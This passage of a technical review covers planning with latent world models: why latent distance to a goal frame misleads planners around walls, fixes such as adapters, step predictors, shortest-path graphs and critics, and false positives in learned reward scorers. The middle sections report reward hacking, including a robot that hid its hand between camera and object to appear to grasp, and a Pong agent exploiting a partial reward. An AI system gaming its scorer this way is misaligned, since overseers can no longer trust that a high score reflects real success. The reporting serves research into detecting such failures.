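Suppose an agent and its goal are on opposite sides of a wall 10 centimetres thick, and the only doorway is 50 centimetres along. The shortest route goes 50 centimetres along the wall, 10 through it and 50 back, 110 in total. Suppose also that the latent distance equals the straight-line distance. The latent distance then starts at 10, rises to 51 at the doorway, and doesn't drop below 10 until the agent has covered 100 of the 110 centimetres.

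Plans that cover at most 25 centimetres are too short to include that drop. The best plan towards the doorway ends 27 centimetres from the goal, while standing still leaves the agent 10 centimetres away, so the planner selects standing still. Replanning doesn't help, because the next search starts from the same place and gets the same scores. Longer plans would reveal the benefit of the detour, but they would require a larger search and increase prediction error.

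An agent that learns from rewards is less exposed to this problem. If it moves 5 centimetres per step and is penalised by its distance to the goal after every step, the total penalty is about 624 for the detour and 10 per step for standing still. Without discounting, the detour has the lower total penalty in any attempt longer than 62 steps. But the agent has to complete the whole detour by chance before it can learn this, and every step towards the doorway lowers its immediate reward.

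### Perfect prediction leaves the distances open

A more accurate world model doesn't necessarily give better distances. Sommer and Schilling call a world model exact if its prediction always equals the embedding of what really happens:

$$h(E(s), a) = E(T(s, a)),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $h$ the predictor and $T$ the true effect of action $a$ in situation $s$. Now take any invertible matrix $A$ and define a new encoder and predictor,

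$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad h_A(z, a) = A\,h(A^{-1}z, a).$$

The new predictor undoes the change of coordinates, makes the old prediction and applies the change again. It is therefore exact too:

$$h_A(E_A(s), a) = A\,h(E(s), a) = A\,E(T(s, a)) = E_A(T(s, a)).$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and two goals are displaced from the agent by $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their distances are 3 and 1, so the second goal is nearer. Let $A$ stretch the second axis fivefold. The displacements become $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, with distances 3 and 5, so the first goal is nearer. The environment hasn't changed, and both models predict every outcome perfectly.

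Sommer and Schilling prove that such a pair of models exists whenever the two displacements are linearly independent, and that the ratio between the distances can be arbitrarily large. The displacements must be independent because a goal that lies in the same direction as another and twice as far away stays twice as far away under every such change.

The theorem shows only that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good latent distances, which may still be good. In practice, training usually includes more than prediction. LeWM's SIGReg loss pushes the embeddings towards equal variance in every direction, so it would penalise a fivefold stretch of one axis. But it sets the scale of each axis without regard to the number of steps to a goal. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the related point that an embedding can contain enough information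 to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that affect which action is best.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested exact prediction by replacing the predictor in LeWM's planner with the simulator, which executed every candidate plan so that the encoder could embed the real result. In the test environment, TwoRoom, a dot in a square arena seen from above must pass through a doorway to reach the other room. With the plain latent distance, success fell from 92% to 84% for goals 25 steps away, and from 24% to 19% for goals 75 steps away. Each figure comes from 100 start and goal pairs with a single random seed for the planner, so the drops could be partly chance, but exact prediction clearly didn't solve the problem.

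For the nearer goals, 11 of the 100 pairs were solved only with the learned predictor. With exact predictions, the dot stopped beside the doorway in all 11, typically 50 pixels from the goal, where moving straight towards the goal at first increased the latent distance. You et al. suggest that the learned predictor's errors sometimes made the forward move look better than it was.

### Latent distance in two rooms

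*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* measures latent distance in TwoRoom using an independent reproduction of LeWM. It places the dot at recorded positions, encodes the resulting frames, and compares latent distance with straight-line distance in the arena's own units for 7,140 pairs.

| True distance | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.18 |
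| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

Latent distance is a good guide near the goal but becomes a poor one beyond about 20 units. After about 80 units it stops rising, so positions 80 and 300 units away get nearly the same score. Beyond 120 units it falls slightly, by less than 4% from its peak to the last distance band. Because the scores at this range differ so little, even that small drop can be enough to steer a planner away from the goal.

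The planner's failures fit this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of its 37 failures, the dot finished further from the goal than it had started.

The embedding contained the information the planner needed. A linear probe fitted on 350 positions recovered the dot's position in 150 others with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 units. The predictor was not at fault either. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictor's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

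The study then changed only the planner's cost and left the encoder and predictor frozen. One new cost was the distance between positions decoded by the probe. The other came from a small network trained without position labels to predict how many steps apart two frames of the same recording were. Each version had the same 50 goals, taken from 100 steps later in a recording, and 150 steps to reach each one. The wall ratio in the table compares the cost for pairs on opposite sides of the wall with the cost for equally distant pairs in the same room. A ratio above 1 means the cost is higher across the wall.

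| Planner's cost | Wall ratio | Success, reproduced model | Success, original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 1.24 | 98% | 34% |

The study calculated the wall ratios for the reproduced model. The step predictor planned better than the probe, although it followed straight-line distance less closely, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.99. For pairs 40 to 60 units apart, it predicted 35 steps within a room and 45 across the wall. The probe's decoded positions can't reflect the wall. This supports the idea that planning depends more on reachability than on accurate geometry, though the difference between the two repairs is small, with one failure for the step predictor and six for the probe.

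The ranking reversed with LeWM's originally released weights. The predictor in that version had a larger one-step error, 0.41 compared with 0.12, so its predicted embeddings were less like those of real frames. A step predictor trained only on real frames was off by 10 frames on real pairs and 18 on pairs with a predicted embedding. Training on both kinds of pair reduced this difference to less than one frame, but planning success still reached only 34%. The study attributes the remaining shortfall to the step predictor being a nonlinear network, which is more prone to errors on unfamiliar inputs than a linear probe. That may be true, but training on both kinds of pair had already removed most of the measured mismatch, so something else could also be involved.

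These results come from a single independent author, one environment and one training seed per model. Across the four trained models in the study, long-range success ranged from 14% to 80% and rose with how well latent distance ranked positions. But the models differed in how many past frames and what kind of actions they took as input, so the comparison can't show what makes the distances good or bad.

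Experiments by You and colleagues have since shown the same basic failure. They trained LeWM with three seeds and tested it only on goals in the other room. With plain latent distance, success at 75 steps was 27%, 32% and 31% for the three models, and 28% with the released weights. For one goal they examined closely, latent distance ranked positions within 12 pixels almost correctly (rank correlation 0.91), but over the whole arena its correlation with path length was −0.17. Searching four times as many plans raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of their four tasks.

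### A wall and a maze with general-purpose encoders

LeWM's encoder learns from images of the environment itself, so the problem could be specific to that kind of training. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* studies two encoders trained on ordinary photographs, DINOv2 and I-JEPA (which learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden image patches). Its environments are DotWall, where a ball has to move between two rooms through a doorway, and PointMaze, a U-shaped corridor.

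The study draws a map for each goal by placing the ball at every permitted position and measuring the latent distance from the resulting frame to the goal frame. With both encoders, the distance is often a useful guide close to the goal. Further away, it can be misleadingly low just across the wall, or not fall as the ball approaches the doorway. Neither encoder is consistently better, since the quality of the map depends on the goal.

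The planning tests used only I-JEPA. The study kept the encoder and world model frozen and trained a small network, the *adapter*, which changes the embeddings just before the planner compares them. It tested both versions on 50 start and goal pairs per environment, with goals that hadn't appeared in the adapter's training.

| Test cases | Plain latent distance | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 (54%) | 49 of 50 (98%) |
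| DotWall, same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, opposite rooms | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| DotWall, wall blocks the straight path | 4 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 (82%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| PointMaze, no detour needed | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| PointMaze, detour around the central wall | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

Nearly all the failures with plain distance occurred in the blocked cases, where the ball had to go round something. These are a subset of the cases with opposite rooms. With a different distance measure, the same predictor and search solved most of the blocked cases, so neither can have been the main obstacle.

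To train the adapter, the planner first attempts goals from nearby starting positions, where plain latent distance usually works. The adapter then learns to make later frames from a successful attempt closer to the goal than earlier ones. It does this with a form of the triplet loss that Roy and colleagues tested, using the goal frame in place of a written instruction. Some training pairs also come from failed attempts, whose frames are ranked by how closely they resemble those on successful routes. The planner then uses the improved distance to attempt goals from further away, and training repeats with the new attempts. In DotWall this took 6,121 attempts, of which 5,721 succeeded.

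The adapter, trained on the original layout, still helped when the study moved the wall and door. Plain latent distance put 48.5% of pairs of positions across the wall from the goal in the right order, no better than guessing, while distance with the adapter put 77.1% in the right order. The study didn't test planning in the new layouts. According to the study, covering all the starting positions also becomes much harder when a situation has more dimensions than the ball's two coordinates, as a desk with an arm, a drawer and a mug does.

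### What the repairs need

All of the repairs below still accept a goal frame, but each needs something that a plain comparison of frames doesn't.

| Repair | What it needs besides the goal frame |
|---|---|
| Decoded positions | Measured positions for some frames, and open space between the agent and the goal |
| Adapter | Many attempts, a test of success, and a way to start the agent at chosen places |
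| Step counts from video | Long recordings in time order, preferably of movement towards a destination |
| Value-shaped embeddings | Recordings from the environment, and a newly trained encoder |
| Straightened trajectories | Recordings with actions, and a newly trained encoder and predictor |
| Paths over a neighbour graph | Stored frames that cover everywhere the agent might go |
| Learned critic | Time-ordered recordings, and a separate network for each environment and encoder |

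The requirements in this table are much easier to meet in a simulator than on a real desk. A simulator can return a ball to a chosen starting position thousands of times, whereas on the desk somebody would have to close the drawer and put back the mug each time.

### Learning step counts from video order

The order of frames in a recording already provides an estimate of how many steps it takes to get from one place to another. If frame 40 shows the hallway and frame 70 the kitchen, the camera got from one to the other in 30 steps. That count includes any wandering, so a shorter route may exist.

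*Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Lu, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) presented an early version of this idea. Lu and colleagues let an agent explore small grid mazes at random, then trained an encoder to recognise which situation would follow a given sequence. In a maze with a U-shaped barrier, points on opposite sides of the barrier ended up far apart in the embedding. They then clustered the embeddings and gave the agent an extra reward for entering the goal's cluster. The agent's success rate rose from 61% to 98% in that maze and from 71% to 98% in one with four rooms.

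Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025), in *VLD*, trained a step predictor on about 3,000 hours of video from simulated buildings, people walking through cities and real robots. They adjusted the frame rate so that one step, from one frame to the next, covered about 25 centimetres in every source. For frames $i$ and $j$ from the same recording, with $j$ the later, the training target is $j - i$, and for frames from different recordings it is the maximum of 100. A frozen DINOv2 encoder processes both frames, then a trained network compares them patch by patch and outputs a number of steps and a confidence. The goal is still a picture, but the network predicts the number of steps to it instead of using a latent distance.

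Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's, measured how consistently the predicted distance fell along a route. In simulated buildings unseen in training, learned step counts scored 0.82 within 20 steps of the goal and 0.61 within 100 steps. Without the frames closest to the goal, the score on the longer routes fell to 0.35. A plain distance on the same DINOv2 encoder, trained with VIP's method, scored 0.42 within 20 steps and 0.40 within 100. Learned step counts were better at both ranges, but they too became less reliable as the goal moved out of view.

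The kind of training video also mattered. A predictor trained only on real recordings gave almost the same output for every pair and scored 0.10 and 0.07 in the simulated buildings. Milikic and colleagues think this is because people in walking videos often aren't heading anywhere in particular. Adding simulated walks along shortest paths to a destination fixed this, so even a method based on ordinary video depended on simulated routes with known goals.

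A navigation policy took the predicted distance as an input. It had been trained in simulation on true distances with added errors similar to the predictor's. In one set of simulated buildings, it reached the goal in 90% of trials when given true distances with those errors, but in only 59% when given predicted distances. A competing policy that processed the goal image directly reached the goal in 72%. On a real wheeled robot, the policy using predicted distances did better, reaching the goal in 22 of 25 trials, compared with 15 for the competitor. Every goal was initially out of sight, and the robot often turned in a full circle to compare the predicted distances in different directions.

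### Changing the embedding itself

Another approach is to train the encoder so that the ordinary distance between embeddings is a step count, as VIP did with video of people. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, did it with recordings from the planner's own environment. They use the same definition of value, $V(s, g) = -\lVert E(s) - E(g) \rVert$, with a cost of 1 per step. Training then reduces

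$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}_{x < 0}\right| x^2, \qquad x = -1 + \gamma V(s', g) - V(s, g),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation in the recording. The constant $\tau$, just below 1, gives more weight to evidence that the goal is closer than the encoder currently estimates.

This weighting matters because recordings contain bad routes. Suppose one recorded route from a certain place to the goal takes 10 steps and another takes 30. Minimizing ordinary squared error would give an estimate of 20. With $\tau = 0.9$, the best estimate $d$ satisfies $0.9(d - 10) = 0.1(30 - d)$, so $d = 12$, close to the shorter route's 10 steps.

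The paper compared ten ways of training the models, three of which are in the table below. It tested them on 200 cases in a two-room environment and 80 in mazes whose layouts hadn't appeared in training. The two-room data came in two versions, one with small movements and one with larger ones.

| Encoder training | Rooms, small steps | Rooms, large steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a loss against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
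| Value-shaped, Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value-shaped, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasimetric did best in all three, even though moving between the rooms takes equally long in both directions. Destrade and colleagues think this is because it gives the network more ways to fit the distances. The gains are modest compared with those in DotWall, although the tests differ. Also training the same encoder to predict made planning worse in most cases.

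Distant goals remain difficult because training rarely includes pairs of situations that are far apart, and because discounting makes the value change less with each step as the distance grows. With a discount of 0.98, for example, one more step adds 0.82 to the discounted distance when the goal is 10 steps away, but only 0.13 when it is 100 steps away. A small error in the embedding can then hide whether a movement helped. Random movements also tend to stay in one area, so Destrade and colleagues made sure that half of their two-room recordings went through the door.

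*Temporal straightening* changes the encoder in a different way. According to *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, it trains an encoder and predictor together so that routes the agent can follow become straighter in embedding space. If the route through a doorway were perfectly straight in that space, every step along it would reduce the latent distance to the goal, including steps that take the agent physically farther away. A planner with a short horizon could then follow the detour without planning all the way to its end.

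### Shortest paths between neighbouring frames

You and colleagues leave the encoder alone and use only the short distances it gets right. They take 5,000 frames from the training recordings and connect two frames if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours in embedding space. The length of a connection is the latent distance between its ends. To score a plan, they attach its predicted ending $q$ and the goal $g$ to their four nearest stored frames and find the shortest path:

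$$C(q, g) = \min_{i, j}\left(\lVert q - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g \rVert\right),$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are stored frames near $q$ and $g$, and $D_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between them. If $q$ and $g$ are already close neighbours, the cost is simply their latent distance. The method requires no further training, and each search took at most 7% longer.

| Task and steps to the goal | Plain latent distance | Shortest path |
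|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher, 100 | 81% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 35% | 51% |
| Push-T, 100 | 13% | 28% |

In a control experiment, You and colleagues kept the same stored frames but replaced the path lengths with straight-line distances between embeddings. Success on TwoRoom was only 41%, which shows that the paths made the difference.

The graph is built without checking whether the agent can travel along each connection. Its paths go round the wall only because no recorded frame shows the dot inside the wall, and because the gap across the wall in embedding space is wider than the gap between ordinary neighbours. With half as many stored frames, neighbours were further apart, one connection crossed the wall, and success at 75 steps fell from 96% to 73%. Connecting each frame to up to 60 neighbours also created shortcuts and reduced success to 45%.

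Contact between objects causes similar trouble. A gripper a few millimetres from the cube can't lift it, but looks almost the same as one holding it, so the graph is likely to connect the two frames. The graph's connections also run in both directions, so a path can go backwards through a step that the agent can't reverse. With the simulator in place of the learned predictor, planning with the shortest-path cost solved every TwoRoom case but reached only 36% of the most distant Push-T goals.

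### A critic for the number of steps

A *critic* is a separate network that estimates the remaining cost from one situation to a goal. Sommer and Schilling train theirs on top of a frozen encoder, with the estimate

$$V(z, z_g) = \lVert u(z) - u(z_g) \rVert + \max_j \max\left(0,\; v_j(z_g) - v_j(z)\right),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are outputs of the network. The first part is the same in both directions and the second needn't be. If one component of $v$ were 50 with the mug on the desk and 0 with it on the floor, the second part would add at least 50 to the way up and could add nothing to the way down.

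Training uses time-ordered recordings with relabelled goals, including some from other recordings. The target distance is 1 for a goal one step ahead, and 1 plus the discounted estimate from the next frame for a more distant goal, so estimates of long distances gradually build on those of short ones. As in Destrade and colleagues' method, the loss favours the shorter routes in the data.

They tested the critic with the cross-entropy method on two world models, LeWM and PLDM. In Reacher, the tight tolerance requires each joint to be within 0.05 radians of its target, and the loose tolerance requires it to be within 0.1 radians.

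| Task | LeWM, latent distance | LeWM, critic | PLDM, latent distance | PLDM, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13% | 73% | 52% | 49% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58% | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| Reacher, loose tolerance | 99% | 88% | 97% | 75% |
| Reacher, tight tolerance | 80% | 63% | 80% | 56% |

Doing nothing solves 45% of the cube cases, so the gains there are larger than they look. The critic helped most in TwoRoom with LeWM, but didn't help with PLDM at the same range. In Reacher it made the planner worse, more so with the tight tolerance. The arm has no walls to go round, so the plain distance may already be adequate there, and an estimate of steps may be too coarse to bring both joints within a small tolerance.

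Sommer and Schilling's full method also trains a network to improve the plans, and reached 99% and 94% on the distant TwoRoom goals with the two models. They trained the network without new attempts in the environment, but chose which saved version to use by running 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, world model and distance. Choosing a version required a test of success, which in these simulations used the exact positions of the dot, the joints and the cube.

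## When a frame looks like success and is not

Suppose the goal frame shows the gripper closed around the mug. In the current frame, the fingers may be holding the mug, or they may be hovering in front of it and blocking the camera's view of the gap. If both situations produce the same frame, no encoder can tell them apart. Write $o(s)$ for the frame that the camera records in situation $s$. If $o(s) = o(s')$, then

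$$D\big(E(o(s)), z_g\big) = D\big(E(o(s')), z_g\big)$$

for every encoder $E$, distance $D$ and goal embedding $z_g$. Training with state labels or predicting step counts doesn't change this, because both methods still start from the frame.

### Facts that the last frame leaves out

A second camera at the side of the desk would show the gap between the fingers and the mug. Force is harder to see, whatever the camera angle. A firm grip on the mug looks the same as one that is about to slip, and only a sensor in the fingers or wrist would measure the difference.

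Other facts are missing from the last frame but were visible earlier. Frames from before the drawer closed show the mug that is now inside it. If the arm bangs the mug against the lamp and cracks the mug's far side, the last frame still matches the goal, but a video of the attempt shows the collision. An agent that compares only its current frame with the goal frame can't use those earlier frames.

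A well-known case of the hidden grip comes from work by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict rewards that would explain the answers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the network's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

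$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained to maximise a reward predicted from human judgements. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge.

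This case fooled human evaluators. Nobody compared any embeddings, so we can't tell from it how well a particular encoder would have done. It does show that a single camera view can be ambiguous enough to mislead even a judge who understands the task well.

Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips on the simulated robot tasks. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, and the agents learned much less well from the same number of them. When people made the comparisons, longer clips were more useful than short ones, though less useful per frame, and people needed a while to understand what a short clip showed. More context helps people judge behaviour, but a two-second clip can't include a collision that happened ten seconds earlier.

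### How optimisation finds the errors

In ordinary recordings, fingers that appear to surround a mug are usually holding it. Suppose they are in 95% of such frames. A scorer that gives these frames a 95% chance of success is then right on average. But an agent that learns to put its hand in front of the mug will produce frames that look the same without ever grasping it, and the scorer will still give each one a 95% chance of success.

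Planning and training both make cases like this more likely because they select the behaviours that score highest. Suppose one behaviour in 10,000 hides the mug in this way and scores slightly higher than any real grasp. A test on 200 ordinary videos has a 2% chance of including one. A planner that scores 8,000 candidates for each action, as V-JEPA 2-AC did, has a 55% chance of including at least one, and would then pick it. Over five actions, the chance rises to 98%. These figures assume independent candidates and accurate predictions. A scorer can therefore pass a test on ordinary videos and fail almost immediately in use. Ma and colleagues saw something similar with encoders other than VIP, where giving their search program more candidates often made results worse.

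Learning from rewards adds another difficulty, because the agent's behaviour moves away from whatever the scorer was trained on. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting comparisons between clips only at the start of training, using a program that knew the true reward in place of people. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips had taught the network only part of the true reward. They conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. A latent distance from a frozen encoder gets no such corrections as the agent's behaviour changes.

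### Which kind of error does more harm

A scorer can also miss a real success, which is called a *false negative*. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives harm learning more. A false negative leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without the scorer, whereas a false positive gives it a reason to return to the wrong place.

They support this with a result about *heuristics*, estimates $h(s)$ of the total reward that the agent can still collect from situation $s$. A heuristic is pessimistic in their sense if, in every situation,

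$$\max_a \left( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[h(s')] \right) \ge h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. So the estimate never promises more than the best next step can deliver. This condition limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Huang and colleagues argue that false negatives preserve the limit, while a single false positive can break it.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for finishing, the discount factor is 0.9, and three positions are one, two and three steps from the end. Their true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If a false positive raises the estimate for the farthest position to 1, the condition fails because the best next step is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A false negative can also break the condition. If the estimate for the middle position drops to 0, the condition still holds there but fails at the farthest position, where 0.9 × 0 is less than the estimate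 of 0.81. False negatives don't overestimate values, but the condition requires more than that. The limit is also only an upper bound, and a higher bound doesn't prove that an agent does worse. The theory therefore makes the claim plausible, but most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

In the most direct experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned scorer with one given a game's true subgoals, then either removed a percentage of the subgoal rewards or added a reward of 0.1, a tenth of a real one, to the same percentage of irrelevant situations. The added rewards did more damage. However, a game has far more irrelevant situations than subgoals, so the same percentage produces many more false positives than false negatives. The test probably reflects real scorers, which are mostly applied to failures, but it doesn't show that one false positive is worse than one false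 negative.

The main experiments used three games. Besides the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, these were Minigrid, which sends an agent through rooms with a list of instructions, and Crafter, a flat version of Minecraft. An expert wrote a sentence for each stage of the task. The scorer, CLIP or its video version X-CLIP, gave the agent a reward based on the cosine similarity between the sentence and what the agent had just done. Higher scores are better:

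| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to the sentence | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, one payment above a threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, with less for frequent sentences | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The agent receives the novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, regardless of the instructions. The scorer in the similarity rows uses only the current frame. Another scorer that used changes over time did slightly better on its own (0.150, 19.4 and 10.8).

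An agent with no added reward is in the same position as one whose scorer misses every success. It outperformed agents given the similarity reward in all three games, though only barely in Montezuma's Revenge. This is good evidence that the similarity reward made agents perform worse. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

### Two faults in cosine similarity

Huang and colleagues trace these errors to two faults. They call the first *state entanglement*, in which instructions with similar wording, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", get similar scores even though they lead to different results. The second is *composition insensitivity*, in which an attempt scores well even though it skips a step or does the steps in the wrong order.

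To test for both, they took matching pairs of videos and instructions and spoiled the match. They played videos backwards, put "do not" into instructions, joined two tasks and swapped their order in only one half of the pair, or cut off part of one half. The scores should have dropped, but they stayed high. (One variant is doubtful, because a video that completes two tasks does also complete the first.)

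These goals were sentences, and only some of the conclusions apply to goal frames. The problem with negation doesn't arise, because a photograph can't express what to avoid. Entanglement affects photographs in much the same way as sentences. Two photographs of the desk that differ only in the drawer share nearly all their content, so their embeddings can be close. The order of steps is a bigger problem for frames than for sentences, because one photograph contains no order. The argument about false positives applies to any reward. The sizes of the effects don't apply to frames, because they depend on how CLIP and X-CLIP match sentences to game images, and Minigrid's abstract shapes look nothing like the pictures those networks learned from.

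### A reward that pays once

The remedy in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* is to pay less often. Huang and colleagues collected similarity scores for attempts that really did follow the instruction, and set a threshold $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of them passed. The agent receives 1 the first time it passes the threshold and nothing after that, so it gains nothing by staying near a false match. A second version pays

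$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat{q}] - p(l),\; 0\right),$$

where $p(l)$ is the share of recent passes that came from instruction $l$. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of them, passing it again in the next attempt pays only 0.4.

Giving a single reward above the threshold more than doubled the score in Minigrid but made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Reducing the reward for frequent sentences helped in both games but hurt in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat some actions, such as drinking water, to survive.

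These gains are large compared with the original similarity reward, but much less impressive compared with leaving the scorer out. Adding the improved reward to novelty clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge. It raised the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 57.7 and lowered the Crafter score from 19.7 to 11.0. A strict threshold reduces the harm from a bad scorer, but often doesn't make the scorer useful.

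The threshold is also set using only successful attempts. This controls how many successes pass, but the number of failures that pass is unknown until someone tests the threshold on failed attempts.

### Reward models and human evaluators

The reward models of 2026 are much larger than CLIP, and many take in a whole video. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested three of them against human judgement. All three take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and produce a reward for each frame:

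- ReWiND is a network trained on successful robot videos and artificially spoiled copies.
- GVL asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to analyse the frames and rate the progress in each.
- Dopamine is a vision-language model with further training on automatically generated progress labels.

ReWiND's loss shows what such training rewards. For a successful video of $T$ frames, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2\right],$$

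where $r_t$ is the predicted reward for frame $t$ and $r_t^-$ is the prediction for the same frame of the spoiled copy. The target for a good video is therefore the fraction of it that has already played.

The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which several institutions run robot policies on their own equipment. An evaluator picks a task, runs several policies from similar starting conditions without knowing which is which, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over an attempt. Among all pairs of attempts at the same task with different human scores, they counted how often the model's totals put the two attempts in the same order as the human scores, which guessing would do half the time.

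The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Adding up rewards may account for some of the disagreement, because a slow attempt can collect more reward than a quick one, just as an agent can collect more by hovering near a goal. But it doesn't explain the models' behaviour within a single video.

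In one of these videos, recorded on Tian and colleagues' own robot, the robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl, but the lid knocked the bowl over. All three models still gave high rewards, which kept rising through the collision. In a RoboArena video, a robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate and spilled some outside it. GVL and ReWiND kept increasing their rewards as the nuts fell.

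A goal frame might have caught both mistakes, because a photograph of the finished task would show the bowl upright and no nuts on the table. But the latent distance might not rise enough, since a few nuts cover very little of the picture. And if the lid had hit the bowl without knocking it over, the last frame would still have matched the photograph.

Tian and colleagues consider the objection that the models make these errors because they lack information about force, touch and sound. They reply that people judged these attempts accurately without such information, so the lack of it can't explain all the errors. This is convincing for the bowl and the nuts, which are visible in the videos. It is weaker for the RoboArena comparisons as a whole, because an evaluator standing next to the robot could have noticed things that the cameras missed.

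### What the order of expert frames leaves out

Researchers often test reward models with *value-order correlation*. They take videos of experts doing a task and measure how closely the model's scores follow the order of the frames. If the scores rise throughout the video, the correlation is 1. The test is appealing because video frames already come in order, so no one has to label them.

A program that ignores the picture and outputs the frame number would score a perfect 1 on this measure. Real models don't usually have access to the frame number, but they can use anything that changes steadily in an expert video. In the lid task, the height of the lid and the position of the hands would be enough to order the frames. The bowl stays upright in every expert video, so the score is the same whether the model would penalise a toppled bowl, ignore it or reward it.

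Roy and colleagues' test on expert demonstrations has the same weakness, because a high value-order correlation shows only that a model can track progress when a task is going well.

### Adding failures

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failed attempts in robot datasets. Failures take time and can damage equipment, and researchers who train robots by imitation usually delete recordings of them. Reversing or shuffling a successful video produces an artificial failure, but not the kind in which a robot drops an object and carries on.

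They tested this explanation by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without further training. Written descriptions, such as a note that the robot grasps the right object but fails to let go, made little or no difference. Descriptions together with videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures are usually obvious, such as picking up the wrong object. The combination didn't help with tool use.

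The largest improvement came from adding a reward for each frame of the failed video. Nobody had labelled the frames by hand, so Tian and colleagues asked GVL for ten sets of rewards for a pair of attempts, and kept one that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. With these examples, accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video, the model now lowered its reward sharply when the robot dropped a wiper. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on a task with no recorded failures.

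*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that is trained on failures as well as successes. Its training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. Like the other models, it learns to predict the fraction of a successful video that has passed. It also learns to predict whether the task is complete and to pick the better of two videos for a given instruction.

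The comparison makes it possible to train on failures without deciding how much progress each frame shows. If a robot carries the mug halfway, drops it and picks it up again, it is hard to say whether the last frame shows 30% or 50% progress, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang and colleagues built comparisons from three sources: successes paired with failures, videos paired with the instruction for a different task, and successful videos with part of the action played backwards.

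They tested versions of the model on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which were in the training data. The table gives the value-order correlation on successful videos, how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, and the average difference in final reward between successes and failures. The ranking column is a Kendall correlation. If there are no ties, 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%.

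| Training | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
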